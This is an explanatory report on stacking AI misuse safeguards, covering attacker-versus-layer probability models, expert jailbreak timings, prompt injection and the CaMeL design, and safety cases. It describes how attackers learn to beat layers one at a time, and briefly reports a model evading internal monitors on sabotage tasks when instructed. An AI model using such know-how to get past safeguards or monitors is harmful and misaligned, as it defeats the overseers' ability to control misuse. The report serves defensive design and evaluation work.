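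Many real attackers are probably somewhere in between, because a change that gets past one layer may undo the progress made against another. Suppose each new variation keeps each earlier gain with probability *q*. The three layers then take about 100, 100/*q* and 100/*q*² tries. If *q* is 50%, the total is 700, and if it is 10%, the total is 11,100. At 1%, the total is back to about a million, so the attacker gains nothing by learning. Layers therefore add more protection when an attempt that gets past one tends to fail another.

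*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (smallsilo, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that staged testing defeated a research pipeline that had held up well against ordinary attacks.

### Making the layers hard to separate

A developer can keep the attacker closer to a million tries by making every refusal look the same. Standard wording isn't enough, because a refusal written by the model, an answer that stops partway and a reply from a weaker model all look different. Uniform refusals also give honest users less information. The programmers whose requests OpenAI silently rerouted in February 2026 would have been better off knowing why their model had changed. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a safeguard acted and how to appeal, without identifying the layer.

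Limits on attempts work much better when combined with uniform refusals. If a developer suspends an account after 50 flagged requests, an attacker who needs 300 tries can finish with six accounts, while one who needs a million tries needs 20,000 accounts. The limit also catches honest people. A security worker with a fifth of their requests flagged would reach it after about 250 requests.

A ban doesn't erase what the attacker has learned, so the developer also has to study the failed attempts and fix whatever they exposed.

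OpenAI also makes later tries harder. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk. With this setting on, Astra refuses most of the cybersecurity work with both defensive and offensive uses that it normally allows. The miss rate therefore falls as suspicion grows, instead of staying at 1 in 100. Honest users wrongly rated as higher risk will also get many more refusals.

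### Blockade and delay

Andrew Lohn's *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (2019) presents two simple models of layered defense. In a blockade, the defender wants enough layers that no attacker gets past them all. In a delay strategy, the defender expects attackers to break layers and tries to find and remove the attackers before they finish.

The blockade model has *N* attackers and *n* layers, and each layer fails with probability *p*. By the product rule, one attacker gets past every layer with probability *p*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is:

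L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

The formula assumes that all the layers are equally strong, that they fail independently, and that the attackers do too. Solving it for *n* gives the number of layers a defender needs. The table uses a 1% limit on the chance that anyone gets through:

| How often each layer fails | Layers needed against 100 attackers | Layers needed against 1,000,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 8 |
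| 50% | 14 | 27 |
| 90% | 88 | 175 |

Lohn is optimistic mainly because ten thousand times as many attackers only doubles the number of layers needed. But that number rises quickly as the layers get weaker, so a defender can't easily make up for weak layers by adding more.

Lohn allows for correlated failure with a factor *f*, which multiplies the failure rate of every layer after the first. For Haiku and Opus in Yang's tests, *f* is about 4.7. With failures this correlated, a defender facing 100 attackers would need 11 such layers instead of 5. Even 11 is optimistic, because further judges of the same kind would probably catch a shrinking share of the remaining misses.

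He also found that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among layers hurts. If a thousand people all try the same attack, the defense stops either all of them or none. This lowers the chance that anyone gets through, but the average number of successes stays the same.

The delay model compares how fast an attacker breaks layers with how fast the defender repairs them. If an attacker takes two days to find and break a layer, and the defender takes ten days to notice and repair it, the number of broken layers rises to five and levels off, because by then the defender repairs layers as fast as the attacker breaks them. Six layers are therefore enough to keep one intact, even though each can be broken and the defender is five times slower. However, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so a hundred attackers would require more than 500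 layers. Lohn compares this to whack-a-mole and considers it hopeless for an organization with many attackers.

That version assumes that a broken layer stays visible until someone repairs it. If attackers cover their tracks, the defender can catch them only while they are working on a layer. The chance that an attacker gets through unnoticed is then e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which the defender notices attackers, τ is the time each layer takes to break and n is the number of layers. If the defender needs ten days on average to notice and each layer takes two days to break, the attacker has a 37% chance of getting through five layers unnoticed and a 5% chance of getting through fifteen. Doubling any one of the speed of detection, the time per layer or the number of layers has the same effect.

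Delaying an attacker only helps if the harm takes time, because a model can't take back an answer. OpenAI relies on delay for biology because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, and wants refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". If models become able to give complete help in one answer, friction will protect much less.

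### What a broken layer still gives

Automated attacks such as computer worms usually repeat the same attempt, so the attempts against a given target tend to all fail or all succeed. AI could make each attempt different and let attackers learn from failure. Lohn extended his models to cover such attacks in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), assuming that a layer stays broken once the attacker has beaten it.

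In the extended model, an attacker needs *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed tries on average to break all the layers. For three layers that each fail 1% of the time, this is 297, and the three successful tries bring the total to the 300 above. Each failed try is also a chance for the defender to notice. If the defender catches the attacker on a share *d* of tries, the chance of breaking every layer unnoticed is:

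(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

If each try has a 1% chance of being detected, the attacker's chance of success is 37% against one layer, 14% against two and 5% against three. Detection therefore makes the benefit of layers multiply again, even against an attacker who beats them one at a time. Each new layer still adds only about 100 tries, but the attacker has to go undetected on every try.

Lohn's rough rule is that, to make a breach unlikely, *nd*/*p* must exceed the natural logarithm of the number of attackers by more than a few. That ratio is roughly how many times the defender would expect to catch one attacker over a whole campaign. For 100,000 attackers the logarithm is about 11.5. In his example, 15 layers (*n*) with a failure rate (*p*) and a detection rate (*d*) of 5% each keep the chance of any breach under 5%. Doubling the number of layers or the detection rate reduces it to roughly one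 in 100 million.

Fifteen safeguards would refuse many legitimate requests. If the developer caught attackers on 5% of tries, three layers that each fail 1% of the time would, by the same formula, do slightly better than Lohn's fifteen. A developer with a few good layers may therefore gain more from better account monitoring than from a fourth classifier, though catching more attackers usually means more false alarms too.

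Two of Lohn's assumptions are doubtful for AI safeguards. He assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening, but people do publish jailbreaks. He also assumes that after catching an attacker, the defender repairs every broken layer and the attacker has to start again, but a developer that bans an account without retraining the classifier hasn't repaired those layers.

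Failed attempts also leave evidence that the developer can use to fix a weakness, link accounts that belong to the same person, or learn what attackers want. A second layer gives the developer more time to do this after the first one breaks. But the developer has to log the failures, and on Anthropic's feedback platforms the flag that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

### One very strong layer, or several?

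In a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD argues that a capable enough adversary can get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. No number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a state that can exploit unknown software flaws, so one highly secure layer would be better. A commenter, Chris Leong, compared weak layers to six children standing in a line to stop a tank. OscarD also makes Schneier's argument about complexity.

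Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers want more than one barrier because even a great barrier can fail. In zeshen's view, this doesn't excuse weak barriers, and engineers don't treat depth as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. The NRC's definition, under which safety never depends on one layer, however robust, supports this account. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so someone still has to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

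Lohn's 2019 paper includes a way to compare these choices. He assumed that a layer's price rises in inverse proportion to how close its failure rate is to the best that money can buy. With that limit set at 1%, the same budget could buy any of these stacks:

| Stack | Attempts that succeed if the attacker must beat all layers at once | Failed tries needed if the attacker beats them one at a time |
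|---|---|---|
| 1 layer that fails 4% of the time | 1 in 25 | 24 |
| 3 layers that each fail 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 27 |
| 12 layers that each fail 37% | about 1 in 150,000 | 20 |

If an attacker has to beat every layer at once, the twelve weak layers are easily the best choice. Nearly all of that advantage disappears when the attacker can beat them separately, and the three stacks then perform about equally badly. The single strong layer isn't the best choice in either case, but it would be if strong layers cost less than Lohn assumed, or if the attacker were so skilled that the weak layers failed nearly every time, which is the case OscarD has in mind.

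A single layer may have a flaw nobody knows about. If each layer has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it useless, a developer with one layer has a 10% chance of having no protection, while two layers with unrelated flaws reduce this to 1%. OscarD partly accepts this point, since even an argument that a system is extremely safe might contain a mistake. The case for a single layer is particularly weak for AI classifiers, which nobody can fully inspect.

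OscarD is most concerned about adversaries such as hostile states and superhuman AI systems. When the adversary is the model itself, several layers can weaken at once as it becomes more capable. OpenAI reports that when it instructed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model could sometimes escape the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions on its own.

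### How long expert testers have needed

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

The table combines figures from that report, from a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), and from the GPT-5.5 test in spring 2026:

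| System | Topic | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model tested on two kinds of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
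| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |

The testers broke the earlier system so quickly because they used a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new jailbreak. The institute credits improvements like this to added safeguards, including training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. It found little relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

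The clearest comparison comes from the model tested on two kinds of request. The same experts needed about thirty times as long on biology, the topic the model's developer had defended most heavily. One strong biology monitor could account for most of that difference, so the result doesn't show that the layers' protection multiplied. The institute notes that topics with fewer legitimate uses allow stricter safeguards, so biology may also be easier to defend.

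These times probably underestimate what an outsider would need. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company provided versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its safety monitors' reasoning, and the ability to switch off some protections. Testers with this access can study each layer separately, as in the 300-try case. The institute also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

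The same times overestimate the effort needed by anyone who gets the jailbreak afterwards. Finding the method took seven hours, but if its discoverer publishes it, everyone else can use it until the developer blocks it. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team's methods improve whenever defenses do, so a test that took seven hours in 2025 might take less time now against the same safeguards.

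OpenAI reports that, in cybersecurity jailbreak tests without the outer safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent and refused at those rates, Astra would refuse ten in a row 41% of the time, and Sol about 0.5% of the time. OpenAI also runs a separate test in which attackers adjust over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This test is a better guide than the average refusal rate to how the model would fare against a persistent attacker, though it still leaves out the classifiers and account bans.

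Outside testing of the newest models has been patchy. In September 2026, the UK institute said Anthropic had said that no organization outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

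## How can a developer decide whether to add, merge or remove a layer?

Outside testers can't examine every change to a stack, so a developer has to judge most changes from its own measurements. Four numbers matter for a proposed layer: the share of the current stack's misses it would catch, the false refusals it would add on real traffic, the computing power it needs, and the number of configurations it adds to test. The developer can estimate all four before the layer starts blocking requests, but only an attack on the full stack, with the new layer included, can confirm the share of misses it catches.

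### A worked example

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for what a second layer adds to a first, and it also works with a whole stack in place of the first layer. If the stack misses a share *m* of harmful requests, and the candidate lets through a share *k* of those misses, then:

reduction in the joint miss rate = m(1 − k)

The candidate's miss rate on harmful requests in general doesn't appear in the formula.

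Suppose a stack misses 5% of harmful requests. Candidate A is a classifier similar to one already in the stack, and candidate B works by a different mechanism. The service receives 10 million legitimate requests a day and, at a guess, 100 harmful ones.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stack's current misses it lets through | 90% | 50% |
| Joint miss rate after adding it | 4.5% | 2.5% |
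| Additional harmful requests stopped per day | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Legitimate requests it newly refuses | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Additional false refusals per day | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| False refusals per harmful request stopped | 60,000 | 4,000 |

B is better on both counts. The guess about harmful traffic changes the figures in the last row but not their 15 to 1 ratio.

A developer who tested each candidate alone might still choose A, because these figures are compatible with A missing 8% of all harmful requests and B missing 40%. Yang found the same kind of reversal. A rule layer and a fourth judge had nearly the same miss rate, but the rule layer caught about four times as many of the other three judges' misses.

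The developer should also compare B with a change that adds no layer, such as making an existing classifier strict enough to refuse another 0.1% of legitimate requests. If the stricter classifier cuts the joint miss rate from 5% to 4%, B is worth considering. If the rate falls to 2%, the developer gets more protection than B would give and has nothing new to maintain.

Compute is easy to compare, since a layer that runs on every request uses the same amount whether or not it stops anything. The number of configurations depends on how the developer installs the layer. A service that runs eight stacks for different products and customers could have sixteen if each customer can switch B on or off. If B is always on, the service still has eight, but each needs testing again.

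### Measuring the difference

The stack's current misses are a small part of any test, which makes *k* hard to estimate. With 1,000 harmful requests and a 5% miss rate, the developer has only 50 misses to test a new layer on. If B catches 25 of them and A catches 5, B's true catch rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%, and A's from 4% to 21%. That is enough to tell A from B, but if the stack missed only 0.5%, the developer would need 10,000 harmful requests for the same precision.

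A saved list of misses also can't show how attackers will respond to the new layer. The developer therefore has to attack the whole stack with and without the candidate, using the same harmful requests and letting the attacker adapt each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no gain from combining several pairs of layers, which testing the layers separately had not predicted.

A developer can measure a layer's benefit by comparing the outcome of each request with and without it. In a test of Alotaibi and Ahmed's garble-and-vote safeguard, 43 of the first attacker's 300 attempts succeeded only without the safeguard, and 15 succeeded only with it. The safeguard therefore reduced successful attempts by 28, and a developer who counted only the 43 it stopped would overstate its benefit by about half.

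Some of the difference may come from the test itself. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran identical prompts, 6.3% of the responses changed, even though the model always picked the most likely next word. When their AI grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the answer was harmful differed 4.7% of the time. Variation of that size could easily hide the improvement from a candidate like A, which would cut misses from 50 to 45. The developer should run the unchanged stack more than once to measure this variation.

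Harmless traffic is easier to collect. The candidate layer can score real requests without blocking any, as Anthropic's classifiers did in their shadow deployment, and the developer counts only the requests that it would refuse and the current stack wouldn't. The developer should count these separately for security workers, biologists and other groups that get flagged often. If any layer rewrites prompts, the developer also has to send legitimate requests through the full stack, since layers together can cause refusals that none causes alone.

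### How chemical engineers decide which layers count

Engineers at chemical plants face a similar decision about valves, alarms and trained operators. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which considers one cause of an accident and one consequence at a time, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *LOPA*. They estimate how often the cause occurs, multiply that by each layer's probability of failing when needed, and compare the result with the company's limit for tolerable risk.

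LOPA relies on the product rule, so it has strict requirements for the layers it includes. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a safety consultancy, says that an independent protection layer (IPL) must at least be effective, independent and auditable, and that engineers often misapply these requirements.

Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without protection. An alarm fails one time in ten when needed, and an automatic valve fails one time in a hundred. If the two layers are independent, the tank should overflow once in 10,000 years. But if both rely on the same level sensor, the engineers can count only one. Primatech suggests counting the less reliable layer to be cautious, which gives one overflow in 100 years for the same equipment.

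A layer is effective if it prevents the harm when it works as designed, and for an AI safeguard that depends on the attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a nonsense string produced by an automated attack, but none of the 100 that the first attacker had written in fluent English. The middle probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the fluent attacks. By LOPA's rules, a developer could credit the filter against nonsense strings and the probe against plain requests, but could not credit either against fluent attacks. Primatech likewise notes that a safeguard in an industrial plant may count in one scenario and not in another.

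A layer also has to act in time to be effective, so a ban after a day of suspicious requests wouldn't protect against harm that takes only one answer from the system.

Independence is harder to satisfy. Under Primatech's definition, a layer doesn't count if the conditions that made another layer fail also affect it, so two classifiers that struggle with the same requests wouldn't both count. The layer must also be independent of whatever started the problem, so an identity check wouldn't count against an attacker with a stolen account.

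LOPA's rule of crediting only one of two overlapping layers underestimates their combined protection when they overlap only partly. For the judges Haiku and Opus in Yang's tests, the rule would predict about twice the joint miss rate that Yang measured. A developer can usually run both layers on the same requests and use the measured rate instead. LOPA's rule is a sensible default when nobody has done that.

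Auditability means someone can periodically check that the layer is still installed, working and as reliable as claimed. A developer can do this for a classifier by sending it known harmful requests. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* warns that plants often don't consider auditability until someone has to do the audit. The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms was a similar failure.

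Primatech summarizes a longer list of seven attributes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. Two of the additions fit AI stacks well. Access security limits who can change or disable a layer, and management of change requires people to review and approve modifications first. The flag that caused Anthropic's gap should have failed both tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that reliability models for redundant parts assume a fixed distribution of demands, whereas an attacker chooses the demands after studying the layers. That assumption therefore doesn't carry over from plants to AI systems. The risk reduction credited to a classifier can disappear on the day someone publishes a new jailbreak, so the developer has to audit the classifier with new attacks as well as old ones.

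### Adding a different kind of layer, or merging two

Reading the current misses can show which change is likely to help. If they share a feature that another method could easily detect, such as a dangerous command hidden in ordinary conversation, a new kind of layer is a good candidate. If people can't tell the misses from legitimate requests, another layer that reads the same text will probably catch few of them or refuse many legitimate requests. Information about the account or its earlier requests may help more.

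Merging two layers is better when each receives only part of the evidence, which is why Cunningham and colleagues merged Anthropic's input and output classifiers. A developer can test for this by giving the cases both layers missed to a single classifier that reads everything the two layers read. If it catches most of them, the layers missed them because the evidence was split. Combining the two existing scores wouldn't fix this, since neither layer reads the whole exchange.

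When one layer replaces two, a single bad update can disable both checks. The developer can run the old pair alongside the merged layer for a while, without letting the pair block anything, to find requests that the merged layer no longer catches. This uses extra compute, but only until the developer trusts the merged layer.

### Replacing filters by removing a permission

Some harms are possible only because the system has a permission it doesn't need for the task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A developer can screen what the agent reads with several classifiers, each of which will miss some attacks, or design the agent so that text from a web page can't determine where the agent sends a file.

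CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does the latter. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. One language model writes a plan from the user's request, and another reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. A program called an interpreter then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every use of a tool. If an attacker changes the recipient's address in a document, the rules can stop the agent from sending private data there, even if no model notices the change.

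Saltzer and Schroeder would probably have preferred CaMeL to a stack of filters, because its interpreter is ordinary software whose rules people can read. CaMeL still has several parts, and someone has to write the rules correctly, but its protection depends less on guessing what an attacker's text will look like.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, while task performance remained "comparable". A developer needs a more exact figure, because every task the agent can no longer complete is one that legitimate users can't rely on it for. We expect the most trouble with tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as following the instructions in an email from a colleague.

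Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, and 10 of them contain an injection. Filters that miss 5% of injections let through an average of one attack every two days. If the redesigned agent stops every attack but fails at 2% of the tasks it used to complete, it loses 200 tasks a day, or 400 for each additional attack prevented. That may be worthwhile for an agent that moves money but not for one that sorts recipes. The developer could also use the strict design only for tasks that involve payments or private files, but would then have to run two systems.

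CaMeL doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy. A developer who wants to block requests for malware still needs the other safeguards. Withholding a capability from unverified accounts is closer to CaMeL's approach, though honest users with unverified accounts lose the capability too.

### Removing a layer

A layer is a candidate for removal if taking it out doesn't measurably increase misses and does reduce false refusals, compute or configurations. But this test can mislead when two layers do the same job. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, unprotected Vicuna gave harmful answers to prompts with the nonsense string 32% of the time. The likelihood filter and the guard model each reduced this to zero on their own. Removing either one from a stack that contains both would therefore probably make no difference, but a developer who removed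 both for that reason could lose the protection completely. The developer has to test the remaining layers again after each removal.

The filter might also be useful if a wrong setting switches off the guard model for some traffic. To find out, the developer can repeat the test with the guard model disabled. If the filter still stops little, there isn't much reason to keep it. If it stops a lot, keeping it has almost no downside here, since it refused no more legitimate requests from JailbreakBench than Vicuna did alone. The developer would need a much better reason to keep a layer as a backup if it refused a quarter of those requests.

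A developer can remove a layer in stages, first turning off its blocking but still logging what it would have blocked. Turning the blocking back on then takes one change. This isn't suitable where a single harmful answer would be catastrophic. In that case, the developer should rely on internal tests first.

Sometimes a layer is unnecessary because the model can't do the harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability and so doesn't need heightened safeguards. Once the model has the capability, the developer needs a control case, which is based on the safeguards. A small model that only sorts support emails may qualify for an inability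 case and not need most of the safeguard layers. The developer has to reassess this whenever it replaces the model, because the argument applies only to the model it was made for.

### Official guidance and safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is enough. The list should include safeguards that keep the others working over time. Developers may gather evidence by red-teaming the safeguards together or individually.

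Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that component tests aren't interchangeable with tests of the whole stack, since component tests made their stack look better than it was. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* allows both because testing everything at once is often difficult, and it describes how to test parts separately and combine the results.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, apply that method to an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer uses refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and retraining every 24 hours on newly found attacks.

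The red team attacks nearly all of this together, but the developer doesn't ban anyone, because bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use. Testing bans separately is reasonable because a ban doesn't change the text that the classifiers read. Testing a prompt-rewriting safeguard separately from a classifier would be much riskier, because rewriting can change that text.

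The result is a curve showing how much time a person must spend evading the safeguards to get a given number of harmful requests answered. Clymer and colleagues then feed it into a model of how much misuse the assistant would cause:

expected harm per year = a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the harm from each success. The average covers people who are willing to spend different amounts of time. Subtracting the harm expected without the AI assistant gives the harm that the assistant adds. The safeguards work by slowing people down. Someone who would reach a certain chance of success after 60 days and *r* requests to an unprotected model now needs 60 days plus the time the curve gives for evading the safeguards *r* times.

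In this model, a layer's value is the time it adds over the whole project, which can differ greatly from the time it takes to break once. Suppose a project takes 60 working days, and finding a universal jailbreak takes seven hours, as it did for the UK institute's experts with one system. If the jailbreak keeps working, the safeguards add about one day. If the developer finds and fixes each jailbreak within five working days, the attacker needs at least 12 jailbreaks, which take 84 hours, or more than ten working days. Faster repairs may therefore add more time than another classifier that takes three hours to beat once.

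Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer who promised to respond within one month would have had enough time. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say such a case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the developer couldn't respond quickly enough.

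Their safety case also needs to claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the released product, and that the developer will keep them in place. The UK institute couldn't confirm the first claim for GPT-5.5's final stack, and Anthropic's disabled classifiers would have made the second false. Adding a layer makes both claims harder to support, because it is one more thing that can differ between the test and the product.

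### Published tests with layers removed

Developers have published some of the comparisons this procedure requires, such as Anthropic's tests of probes against classifiers and OpenAI's refusal rates without the outer safeguards. These results show how particular parts perform, but not how many more harmful requests would succeed if either company switched off one layer of its full set of safeguards.

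Such a test is technically possible, because OpenAI has let the UK institute's testers switch off some of its protections. Publishing every result could help attackers by showing them which layer blocks the most attacks. The institute's guidance suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant third parties for critique and possibly publish a redacted version. The full version could include, for each layer, the miss rate and the false refusal rate with that layer removed.
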